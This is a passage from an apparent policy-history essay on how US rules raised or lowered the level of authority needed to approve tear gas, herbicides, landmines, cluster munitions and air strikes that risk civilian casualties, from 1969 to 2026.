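Biological weapons were the easiest to give up, as realists would expect. The Joint Chiefs were the only agency that wanted to keep a full capability, and others at the October meeting pointed out that the weapons took days to work and had uncertain effects. Kissinger thought the biological programme's low priority was itself a kind of tacit arms control, because high-level interest sometimes raises a programme's priority. If he was right, requiring the White House to decide on a weapon can also increase support for it.

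Nixon left tear gas and herbicides, which commanders were using, out of the renunciation. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* promised a separate memorandum on who could authorise them. Kissinger's staff had pressed the question a month earlier. The Joint Chiefs' directives already required presidential authorisation for every chemical agent except these two, and *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* suggested that Kissinger raise the exception at a meeting because of its "possible political and military implications". At that meeting, Vincent McRae of the White House science office asked whether using tear gas in a war other than Vietnam would need a new presidential decision, and nobody was sure.

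On 17 November, State Department officials drafted a version of the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969) under which the president would authorise tear gas for a particular theatre and approve the categories of situation in which troops could use it. Genuine riot control and base security would be exempt. Any military use of herbicides would need his authorisation.

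The rule came on 11 August 1970, in a memorandum known as NSDM 78, eight days before Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. Kissinger (1970), in *Memorandum for the President*, reported that the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the authorisation rule issued, with guidance on what to say in public, before anyone decided how to present the treaty to senators. The Defense Department saw no need for that.

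Moorer (1973), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained in *Memorandum JCSM–487–73 From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)* that the delay in getting authority under the new rule could cancel the advantage of using tear gas. He was thinking of evacuating civilians, rescuing kidnapped Americans and defending nuclear weapons stored abroad. He wanted the president to approve tear gas in advance wherever troops could already use lethal force as a last resort. Commanders could get authority beforehand by writing it into a contingency plan, but he thought it impractical to write one for every likely emergency.

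### The Senate holds out

Nixon asked the Senate to accept the Protocol on the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in March 1971 and then asked him to reconsider. Its chairman, J. William Fulbright, said that without some change the committee would take no further action, at least until the administration finished a study of how useful the chemicals would be after Vietnam.

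The State Department's congressional office predicted that the treaty would miss the two-thirds majority it needed if Nixon's interpretation was attached. It would probably also fail if senators wrote in the opposite interpretation while he still objected, but would almost certainly pass if he changed his mind. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1971) includes these forecasts and says that herbicides could cause serious political damage at home and abroad.

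Herbicide operations were already shrinking by then. The White House announced a phase-out in December 1970, and the military command in Vietnam ended crop destruction and spraying from fixed-wing aircraft in February 1971. That month, Secretary of State William Rogers urged Nixon to stop all herbicide use in Vietnam immediately. In the State Department's *The Geneva Protocol* (1971), he called this the one policy question left to resolve before the Senate would consent to the protocol. Nixon instead decided in August to let troops keep using herbicides to clear vegetation around their bases until December, after Kissinger (1971) advised him that protecting the troops outweighed significant political damage.

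The impasse lasted three more years and began to hold up another treaty. Nixon had sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate in August 1972. By 1974 it needed only American, British and Soviet ratification to take effect, and Britain and the Soviet Union were waiting for the United States. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Gerald Ford that only 4 of the Protocol's 98 parties agreed with the American view of tear gas and herbicides, while 52 had expressly rejected it. The Pentagon still wanted the option of using both. Kissinger proposed giving up most uses as national policy, which would avoid admitting that the United States had broken the law in Vietnam. He acknowledged that critics might say such a policy was easier to reverse than a treaty obligation.

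Senators got a broader renunciation of tear gas than Kissinger first offered. Under Ford's instructions of 2 November 1974, the United States would have given up tear gas only "as an offensive weapon of war to facilitate or increase casualties". Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, then talked to key senators and reported that they would probably consent to a "broad though not exclusive" renunciation. In his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, he asked Ford to let him announce it at a hearing on 10 December. Ford agreed, and in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 281* he tied the change of policy to the Senate's consent. Six days after the hearing, the Senate approved the Protocol by 90 votes to none, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1116* (1974).

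### Executive Order 11850, clause by clause

Ford signed the order on 8 April 1975. Its full text appears in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code and is short enough to go through here.

The opening clause renounces the first use of herbicides in war, except to control vegetation inside American bases and around "their immediate defensive perimeters" under the same regulations that apply in the United States. Nixon had protected this use in 1971.

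The same clause also gives up being the first to use tear gas and similar agents in wartime. It makes an exception for "defensive military modes to save lives such as" these four:

- (a) controlling riots, including riots by prisoners of war, in areas under direct and distinct US military control;
- (b) situations in which an enemy uses civilians to mask or screen an attack, and gas can reduce or avoid civilian casualties;
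- (c) rescue missions in remote areas for downed aircrews and passengers, and for escaping prisoners;
- (d) protecting convoys from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups in rear areas, away from immediate combat.

The words "such as" make the four situations examples, so a president could, without amending the order, approve another defensive use that would save lives. The November wording allowed every use except those that were both offensive and meant to cause casualties, whereas the final version requires whoever wants to use the gas to justify it.

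Section 1 requires the secretary of defence to ensure that the armed forces use no riot control agent or herbicide in war "unless such use has Presidential approval, in advance". The renunciation applies only to first use, but the approval requirement has no such limit, so on its face it also covers retaliation and the permitted defensive uses. It leaves open whether the president must approve each use separately or can approve use across a whole theatre or type of mission, as the State Department had proposed in 1969. It also makes no exception for emergencies in which nobody can reach the president. Section 2 leaves the detailed regulations to the secretary of defence.

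### Stigma, law and the bargain over ratification

The order's renunciation was plainly a condition of the Senate's consent to the treaty. The Pentagon opposed giving up the option, Ford made the policy conditional on the vote, and Iklé had settled the wording with senators. But the requirement for presidential approval was older. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 279*, Kissinger stated that the authorisation requirements of August 1970 "remain in effect". In 1975 the rule became public and acquired limits on what the president would approve. The Senate had influenced the 1970 rule only indirectly, through officials who wanted it in place before the treaty went up for debate.

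The legal dispute gave the critics leverage. If the Protocol had clearly not covered tear gas, Fulbright's committee would have had no reason to hold it back. But lawyers' doubts alone had changed little when State Department lawyers thought in 1969 that using gas in Vietnam was illegal, and troops kept using it.

Stigma also contributed, although little of it was directed at tear gas itself. Critics objected mainly that permitting any gas would weaken the barrier against all gas, so the older taboo on poison gas, which Price has traced, extended to tear gas. Herbicides drew disapproval for the damage they did to crops, forests and health, and Congress ordered a National Academy of Sciences study of them in 1970. Opposition to the Vietnam War probably strengthened both complaints, and nobody can now separate its effect from that of disapproval of the chemicals.

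Fear of escalation also played a part, because officials worried that an enemy might treat tear gas as the start of chemical warfare and respond with something lethal. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group pointed out that this had not happened in Vietnam, and the concern applied most to the Soviet Union, against which tear gas would be of little use anyway. When officials raised the approval question in 1969, they gave both political and military reasons. The political reasons seem to have mattered more afterwards, since the State Department and the arms control agency pushed for the rule while the military did not.

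### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Iraq

The order stayed in force after the controversy ended, partly because the Senate later protected it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, forbids its parties to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare" but allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. It does not define "method of warfare", so states can disagree about whether the ban covers using these agents in a rescue under fire or against a crowd that shields gunmen.

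When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, it required the president to certify that the convention did not restrict American use of riot control agents, even against combatants, in certain peacekeeping operations or in peacetime operations in areas of conflict where the United States was not a party. The Senate also barred him from altering or eliminating Executive Order 11850, which partly addressed the weakness Kissinger had acknowledged in 1974. But this preserved the order's exceptions along with its approval rule, so senators who wanted to keep tear gas available had as much reason to support it as those who wanted to restrict it.

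In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to the House Armed Services Committee that without the president's permission troops could sometimes shoot people but could not use a non-lethal agent on them. Despite his objection, he still needed the president's approval, and in April the Pentagon said that President George W. Bush had authorised tear gas for American forces in Iraq. A Pentagon official, Joseph Benkert, later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the administration thought it could interpret the order more loosely, which would relax the limits without changing who approves.

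The order still appears to be in force. The U.S. Code file that the Government Publishing Office certified on 13 April 2026 includes it with no note of amendment or revocation.

It is much harder to establish how often commanders have asked for approval under the order, because it does not require anyone to report requests or decisions to Congress or the public. Even in 1971, with full access to military records, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group could not work out how often troops in Vietnam had used gas for each purpose. Presidents did grant permission in wartime, as with Johnson's approval in 1965, Nixon's extension for herbicides in 1971 and Bush's decision in 2003. These cases cannot be used to estimate an approval rate, because refusals, and requests that cautious officers never sent, are less likely to become public.

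### Whether the rule lasted because tear gas matters little

A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that the order survived because the military gave up almost nothing by accepting it. Masks protect against tear gas, and Kissinger told Ford that it might give no relative advantage against the Soviet Union or another major power. American ground troops had left Vietnam by the time Ford gave up most uses. When the approval rule first appeared in writing in 1970, commanders were still fighting there, but Johnson had already authorised tear gas for that war.

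The military, however, considered the gas useful and wanted to be able to use it. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group called its value in Vietnam "unquestioned" against an enemy with few masks. It had often been decisive in rescuing airmen under attack, and in some operations no other weapon could have worked. The Joint Chiefs fought to keep the option in 1974, a year after Moorer had complained about delays, and Rumsfeld made much the same complaint thirty years later.

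The order was tolerable because it made exceptions where the need was strongest, including rescues, attacks screened by civilians, and clearing vegetation around a base. The main loss was the offensive use of tear gas to drive soldiers out of bunkers and kill them, which had saved American lives in Vietnam. For other uses, a president can approve a whole campaign in advance, which gives commanders roughly the freedom they had before for the rest of that war.

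## Landmines and cluster munitions: approval levels that rose and fell

Every president since 1975 has kept the approval rule for tear gas, but the United States has reversed its landmine policy four times since 2004. The lowest office that could authorize landmine use has shifted between the president and a regional commander. Most states have renounced antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions by treaty, which makes the stigma on both weapons easy to document. The United States joined neither treaty, so its rules can show whether stigma raises the approval threshold in a country that has not accepted a ban, and whether the higher threshold lasts when the military wants the weapon again.

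### What the weapons do and how the bans came about

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. Armies lay mines to slow an attack and steer the attackers towards their guns. A mine will explode under a farmer as readily as under a soldier, and ordinary mines stay dangerous for years after the fighting ends. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions, so that one shell can hit many targets. Submunitions that fail to explode remain dangerous, much as mines do. Manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while clearance specialists have often reported 10 to 30 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022). The Red Cross estimates that between 9 million and 27 million unexploded submunitions remained in Laos after the American bombing of the 1960s and 1970s,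 and that they have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

Much of the harm therefore falls on civilians after the battle, when no commander can prevent it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and that at least 84 per cent of the recorded casualties were civilians.

Human Rights Watch, which later helped start the campaign against autonomous weapons, co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In May 1996 governments tightened the mine rules in an older treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but armies could still scatter antipersonnel mines that self-destructed after a time. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans its members from using, producing or transferring any antipersonnel mine, including those that self-destruct, and lets them keep only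 a few for training people in clearance. The landmine campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize the same year. The convention does not cover mines designed for vehicles.

Cluster munitions followed a similar course a decade later. Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon in 2006, mostly in the last three days of the war, after the ceasefire terms had been agreed. Nearly a million submunitions were left unexploded. Norway and other governments, frustrated with slow talks under the older convention, began their own in 2007. On 30 May 2008 they agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans using, developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring the weapons. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the talks.

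Eighteen members of NATO, including Britain, France and Germany, signed the cluster convention, so America's closest allies gave up a weapon that it kept. But the convention lets its members fight alongside countries that have not joined. American officials had worried that earlier drafts would disrupt NATO operations. Under the final text, allies did not have to choose between the treaty and the alliance, but they lost much of their leverage over which munitions American forces used.

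### Who could approve use under American policy

Bill Clinton came closest to accepting the mine ban. According to the Arms Control Association, he pledged in 1998 to stop using all antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003, and to join the Ottawa Convention by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives. George W. Bush dropped both pledges in February 2004, after a two-and-a-half-year review. According to Human Rights Watch (2004), this made the United States the first country to state that it would never join.

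The table lists the main policies since then. The approval levels for mines in 2004, 2020 and 2025 come from the government's own texts: the US State Department's *New United States Policy on Landmines* (2004), the US Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) and the US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025). Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* describes the 2014 rule, and the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* describes Joe Biden's 2022 rule. The first approval level for cluster munitions comes from a cable to American embassies, the US State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), and the Arms Control Association confirms that the 2017 policy kept it. "Persistent" mines have no mechanism to destroy or deactivate themselves. A combatant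 commander is the four-star officer who commands all American forces in a region or function and reports to the defence secretary.

| Date | Weapon and rule | Lowest office that could approve use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Persistent anti-vehicle mines outside Korea, until the end of 2010 | The president |
| June 2008 | Cluster munitions that leave more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded | A combatant commander through 2018, then nobody |
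| 2014 | Antipersonnel mines, on the Korean Peninsula only | Nobody elsewhere |
| November 2017 | Cluster munitions above the 1 per cent limit, with no end date | A combatant commander |
| January 2020 | Non-persistent mines anywhere, in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" | A combatant commander, who notifies the defence secretary afterwards |
| 2022 | Antipersonnel mines, on the Korean Peninsula only | Nobody elsewhere |
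| December 2025 | The same as in January 2020, as an interim policy | A combatant commander, who notifies the secretary afterwards |

Where the table lists "nobody", no officer could approve use until the policy was changed. Changing the mine policy required the president, but the Pentagon's leaders could change the cluster munition policy themselves.

The only rule that required the president's approval covered persistent anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not ban. The Bush administration argued that these mines did serious humanitarian harm, and cited a report that they blocked up to 70 per cent of Angola's roads. The requirement was a transitional measure before the United States stopped using them altogether after 2010. At the same time, Bush let the forces keep self-destructing antipersonnel mines, which the convention does ban and which Clinton had meant to give up.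 The highest approval threshold therefore applied to a weapon that was being phased out, while the more stigmatised antipersonnel mines became easier to use.

The 2020 policy lowered the threshold furthest. Under the rule it replaced, no officer could order antipersonnel mines laid outside Korea. The new policy let a combatant commander do so anywhere, provided that the mines destroyed themselves within 30 days and had a backup that deactivated them. The defence secretary would hear about it "as soon as practicable" after the commander had given permission. The 2025 text repeats this arrangement almost word for word. One difference is that the 2020 policy still required the Pentagon to dismantle the persistent mines in its inactive stockpiles, while the 2025 policy required it to dismantle only mines that no longer worked or were unsafe.

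The clearest rise in an approval threshold came with cluster munitions in 2008. Until then they had been ordinary weapons. The Congressional Research Service quotes an official as saying that every American combat aircraft could use them and that they made up as much as half of the artillery and rocket support for some units. Defense Secretary Robert Gates's policy of 19 June required a four-star officer's approval for any that exceeded the 1 per cent limit, and would have banned those weapons from 2019 with no waivers.

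Stigma very probably prompted that policy. Gates signed it 20 days after more than a hundred governments had agreed on the ban, and Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure* attributed the change to growing international pressure. The State Department wrote its cable to answer questions about the policy from Britain and Australia. But Gates's purpose was to keep the weapon. A State Department official had said in May that Washington preferred technical improvements to a ban, and the Pentagon allowed ten years for replacements because it did not want to lose the capability in the meantime. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008) criticized the policy for allowing another decade of unrestricted use. That description leaves out the new approval requirement, though the campaigners had reason to doubt that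 the requirement would stop a commander who wanted the weapon.

Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the prohibition in November 2017, thirteen months before it was to begin. Pentagon officials called the deadline "an aspirational goal", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017). Shanahan's memo set no new deadline and allowed the purchase of munitions that did not meet the 1 per cent limit if they had other safety features, such as a mechanism to disarm or destroy them within 15 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know*. The rule against waivers had bound commanders, but the department could replace its own policy with another memo. The new policy kept the requirement for a combatant commander's approval.

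### What changed in a country that had not joined

American forces used far fewer of both weapons after the campaigns began. In the 1991 Gulf War they scattered 117,634 mines over Kuwait and Iraq, mostly from aircraft, according to Human Rights Watch. In the next three decades, their only known use of antipersonnel mines was in Afghanistan in 2002, when special forces laid some while waiting for a helicopter to evacuate them. The United States reserved the right to use antipersonnel mines in Kosovo and Iraq and shipped some to both regions, but commanders apparently left them in storage. This is better evidence of restraint than if they had had no mines.

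American use of cluster munitions had almost stopped five years before Gates required a combatant commander's approval, so his rule cannot have caused the decline. American and British forces fired almost 13,000 cluster munitions in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Since then, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor has recorded only one American attack with them, in Yemen in December 2009. Disapproval may have contributed to the decline, since civilians had been dying from submunitions in Afghanistan, where some were the same colour and size as the food packets that American aircraft were dropping. But cluster munitions suit massed formations, and the insurgents whom American troops fought after 2003 seldom gathered in them. Precision weapons had also improved so much that the Congressional Research Service suggested that cluster munitions might be losing their military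 relevance, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* (2017) noted.

Production and exports followed the stigma more closely. An appropriations law for 2008 allowed exports only of cluster munitions that met the 1 per cent standard, and recipients had to promise to fire them only at clearly defined military targets, away from places where civilians were known to be. The army decided that December to stop buying a rocket warhead whose submunitions failed up to 5 per cent of the time. In 2014 Barack Obama banned the production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines as well as their use outside Korea. According to the Stimson Center, a research group in Washington, his administration also promised to work towards joining the Ottawa Convention and, outside Korea, not to help other countries do what the treaty forbids.

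In 2026 American officials were still using the stigma around cluster munitions to criticize others while buying the weapons themselves. In February reports emerged of a Pentagon deal worth at least $210 million for cluster munitions from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, condemned Iran for firing an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition" at Israel. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) pointed out that American policy still allows such weapons, and expressed hope that his words might reflect a change of view in the military. Like the denials over Syria, Cooper's words are better evidence of stigma than of restraint, since American policy would let him approve the older, less reliable kind.

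### Ukraine and the European withdrawals

The war in Ukraine made both weapons useful again, because large armies were attacking over open ground. In 2023 Biden approved a series of cluster munition transfers to Ukraine. The shipments travelled through Poland and Germany, even though Germany had signed the ban on these weapons.

In November 2024, the United States also agreed to send Ukraine landmines. Mutalov's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (2024) notes that Biden had to change his own policy, which barred such transfers. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin explained that the Ukrainians needed things that could help slow the Russian advance. The decision came as members of the Ottawa Convention, including Ukraine, gathered in Cambodia to review the treaty, and mine survivors protested there. Ukraine received American mines in November and December, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines*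 (2025).

The president decided on both transfers to Ukraine, although a combatant commander could already approve American troops' use of unreliable cluster munitions. Giving weapons to another government involves export law and relations with allies, which no regional commander controls. Biden's mine policy also allowed only him to make the exception. The restrictions did move both decisions up to the president, but he then approved what Ukraine had asked for.

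Some European countries on or near Russia's border went further and left the treaties. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition convention in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five cited the "security situation in our region" (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). These were the first withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention. At least 22 other members and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, and some 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but no government reversed its decision.

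To keep members bound in wartime, the convention delays any withdrawal for six months, and for longer if the member is at war when that period ends. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw quickly, so in July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty until the war was over. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful. The withdrawal rule kept Ukraine in the treaty, but Ukraine has since made and used antipersonnel mines, including some dropped by drones.

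The countries that left are rearming at different speeds. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have talked of laying them along the border and exporting them to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. These decisions are about acquiring mines, and there are no comparable published rules on which Polish or Finnish officer may order a minefield laid, so the effect on approval thresholds can be traced only in the United States.

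American forces may have used mines again within four months of the December 2025 memo. In March 2026, photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, in southern Iran, appeared to show American Gator mines, which are scattered from aircraft. UNN's *US allegedly used landmines in Iranian residential area*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the mines lay about three miles from an Iranian missile base and that experts thought they were meant to hinder mobile launchers. Iranian media reported at least one death. The American command declined to comment. Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the campaign to ban mines, says only that American forces "may have used" the mines, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

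The Gator system can scatter both antipersonnel and anti-vehicle mines, but the experts cited in Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026) could identify only anti-vehicle mines in the photographs. If only anti-vehicle mines were used, neither the Ottawa Convention nor Biden's policy on antipersonnel mines would have barred their use. The new policy covers all non-persistent mines, so it would still have let Cooper authorise their use in Iran and tell the defence secretary afterwards.

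### Whether the rules or the treaties lasted longer

The mine treaty has lasted much longer than American limits on antipersonnel mines. It took effect in 1999, and no member left for nearly 27 years. It still has 162 members. Obama's limit lasted from 2014 to January 2020, and Biden's from 2022 to 2025.

Treaty members take longer to reverse course partly because they destroy their mines. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million in total, and 157 of the 162 members report that they have no stockpile. A government that changes its mind must first find the money and factories to replace its mines, which is why Finland's will not arrive before 2028. The United States kept usable mines throughout, so a new policy could take effect on the day the secretary signed it.

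The comparison overstates the treaty's effect, however, because many of the countries that joined had little need for mines, while American officials always said the United States did need them. The five departing states are a fairer test because they had accepted the ban and gave it up when they came to expect an invasion.

Some American rules have also lasted. The requirement for a combatant commander to approve the use of unreliable cluster munitions has been in force since 2008, under four presidents. It has probably survived because it restricts commanders so little. The officer who must approve the weapon is the one whose forces might need it, and he doesn't need a politician's permission. The ban on persistent mines has also survived every reversal since 2010. The 2020 and 2025 policies both commit to continuing it, though both let the military keep self-destructing mines, which serve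 much the same purpose. Like the tear gas order, these rules have lasted while restricting commanders little.

American policy on mines has followed the party in power more closely than the level of threat. Bush loosened Clinton's limits in 2004, during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, because the treaty would have deprived the country of "a needed military capability". Trump loosened Obama's limits in 2020, when the White House said that they could put troops at "a severe disadvantage" in a conflict. Biden tightened the rules in 2022, the year that Russia invaded Ukraine. Trump rescinded Biden's limits before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the 2025 memo. The memo describes one of the most dangerous security environments in American history, but its explanation of why mines are useful repeats the 2020 text almost word for word, which suggests a settled preference more than a response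 to new events.

Changes in cluster munition policy fit the party pattern less well. A Republican administration introduced the 2008 limit while allies were agreeing on a ban. Another cancelled it in 2017, when the Pentagon was worried about North Korea and Russia and had not bought enough replacements to meet the deadline. The transfers to Ukraine, under Biden, did not follow a change of government, and the war is the obvious cause. The war also led to the European withdrawals, but not until more than three years after the full-scale invasion.

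## Air strikes that risk civilians: when senior approval slows force and when it only records it

The rules on mines and cluster munitions apply to a type of weapon, whatever the target. Ordinary bombs and missiles don't carry the stigma that those weapons do, and in a war zone a commander can often use them without asking anyone. Someone more senior has to decide when officers expect a strike to kill too many civilians, or when the target is outside a recognised war zone. Public anger is mostly about the deaths, although some of it is directed at armed drones themselves.

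### How officers estimate deaths before a strike

The Joint Staff's training briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) reduces the process to five questions. Can the officer positively identify the target? Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method of attack spare them? If not, how many people will the strike injure or kill? And is that harm excessive for the military gain, or high enough that the rules of engagement (the orders on when and against whom troops may use force) require the next level of command to decide?

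Analysts answer these questions in up to five stages. They first draw a circle around the target, with a radius taken from tables of weapon tests. If nothing civilian lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and they go to the next stage, where they may choose a different bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. In the first three stages, a person standing unprotected at the edge of the circle should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The fourth stage assumes that civilians are indoors and measures damage to buildings.

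Only the fifth stage produces a casualty estimate. Analysts multiply the affected area by the estimated population density, which differs between day and night, and then by the share of those people the weapon would hurt. If forty people are likely to be in a restaurant and the factor is 0.25, the restaurant adds ten to the estimate.

A target that still rates "high" at this stage normally counts as "sensitive", and only the president or the defence secretary can approve it. The Joint Staff also lists "potential political consequences" among the things that can make a target sensitive. Under this method, which predates the 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, political attention is therefore a separate reason to require higher approval.

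The estimate leaves out weapons that malfunction, people who happen to be passing and explosives stored at the target. In Mosul on 17 March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. A one-star general had approved the strike without knowing that civilians were inside. Defense Daily reports that the investigating officer concluded the general would have refused if he had known. Nobody expected the deaths, so no limit on expected deaths could have sent the strike to a more senior officer.

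Such errors seem to cause most of the harm. *Guest Post*, McNeal's summary of his research on American targeting, reports that civilians were hurt or killed in under 1 per cent of US Central Command's planned operations that followed the method. In 70 per cent of those cases the forces had misidentified the target, and in 22 per cent a weapon had malfunctioned. A commander had knowingly accepted the harm in only 8 per cent, or fewer than one in a thousand of these planned operations. These figures come from the military and depend on its ability to detect civilian casualties.

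### The strikes that went to Rumsfeld

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, Gordon (2003) reported in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them. Gordon's report in The New York Times drew on an internal briefing and an interview with the allied air commander, General Michael Moseley. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, which cites The Washington Post, also gives a limit of 30. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2009) cited the Times for a limit of 50, apparently confusing the number of strikes with the number of deaths.

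The required level of approval was high, but there is no sign that Rumsfeld refused any strike. Allied aircraft carried out about 20,000 strikes in the war, and roughly one in 400 reached him. If he approved them all, he may have signed whatever he was sent, or officers may have sent him only strikes they were sure he would accept.

Some evidence suggests that officers filtered the strikes. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners had started with more than 11,000 aim points, thrown many out and reduced the expected harm from many others. That left 24 to 28 targets with high estimates of civilian harm, which officers briefed up to President George W. Bush, and American forces hit 20 of them. These numbers do not match Gordon's, perhaps because the official was counting only targets chosen before the war. But the laws of war already required planners to limit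 civilian deaths, so the filtering might have happened without Rumsfeld's rule. If planners had been trimming strikes to avoid needing his approval, their estimates should bunch just below 30, but the Pentagon has not published those estimates.

The approval rule was weakest when commanders were in a hurry. American aircraft made 50 rapidly planned attacks on Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets, while four of the attacks that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. On 7 April, 45 minutes after a report that Saddam Hussein might be in a house in Baghdad, a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on it, killing an estimated 18 civilians. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that there had been too little time for an adequate estimate of the risk to civilians. Without one, nobody could know whether the strike needed Rumsfeld's approval.

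Public disapproval probably did not produce the limit. Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, told Defense Daily that it grew out of a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001 an armed drone found Omar outside his house in Kandahar, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because of four people near him, who Gersten says were bodyguards. Several months later, Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four people near the target, the commander could strike and the lawyers could be told to stand down. This is one officer's recollection, and he clearly thought the lawyers had too much say. If he is right, the limit was meant to protect commanders' authority over strikes within it as much as to send the others up for senior approval.

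### From thirty deaths to one, and back

The limit in Afghanistan was more plausibly a response to disapproval. By about 2010, according to McNeal, a planned strike there needed approval from the defence secretary or higher if officers expected even one civilian casualty. Anger over civilian deaths had been growing. It came mainly from Afghans and their government, while Common Dreams described the American public as indifferent. Afghan officials said that a bombing on 4 May 2009 had killed 147 civilians, and in June the UN envoy, Kai Eide, told NATO defence ministers that there was an "urgent need" to control raids. American commanders had a military reason to respond, since they were fighting alongside the Afghan government and needed Afghans' support.

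The strict limit did not cover troops calling for air support in an emergency. McNeal adds that, according to some reports, the defence secretary's authority later passed down to the head of Central Command. These changes are hard to date because the Pentagon kept them secret. When Senator John Kerry asked in May 2009 whether senior officials still had to sign off on strikes with high expected casualties, the answer appeared in the published hearing record as "(DELETED)".

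Gersten also described how the limits worked in the war against the Islamic State, in which he was a deputy commander. For most targets the limit was zero "for the longest time". When he needed a higher one, he asked his superior, General Sean MacFarland, who eventually told him to call Central Command instead. Gersten sometimes woke its head, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night to ask for authority to risk 15 civilians. He said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. The higher threshold meant that Gersten had to make a phone call, but Austin appears to have left the judgement to him.

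That limit eventually rose. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2016), citing USA Today, says that since the previous autumn MacFarland had been able to order strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians without asking Central Command. Defense Daily dates the change to the end of 2016, so the limit may have been raised more than once.

The Pentagon dropped the numbers from its doctrine in 2018 because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan in 2001, argues that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thinks some limit is needed to force a conversation about how many deaths are acceptable. The evidence from 2003 and from Gersten's calls suggests that the limits at least made someone raise the question,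 but that the conversation could be very short.

### Drone strikes outside war zones

The approval threshold for strikes on suspected terrorists has depended on the place as well as the expected harm. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), known as the Presidential Policy Guidance, governed raids and strikes outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities". In July 2016 those areas included Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, according to the American Society of International Law. A strike in Yemen therefore had to pass tests that did not apply to the same strike in Syria.

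Under the guidance on drone strikes, several agencies reviewed each proposed target and the president made the final decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for Deadly RPA Strikes Released*. Action was supposed to follow a plan wherever possible, so one presidential decision could cover more than one missile. A strike required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. PBS reported that the target also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

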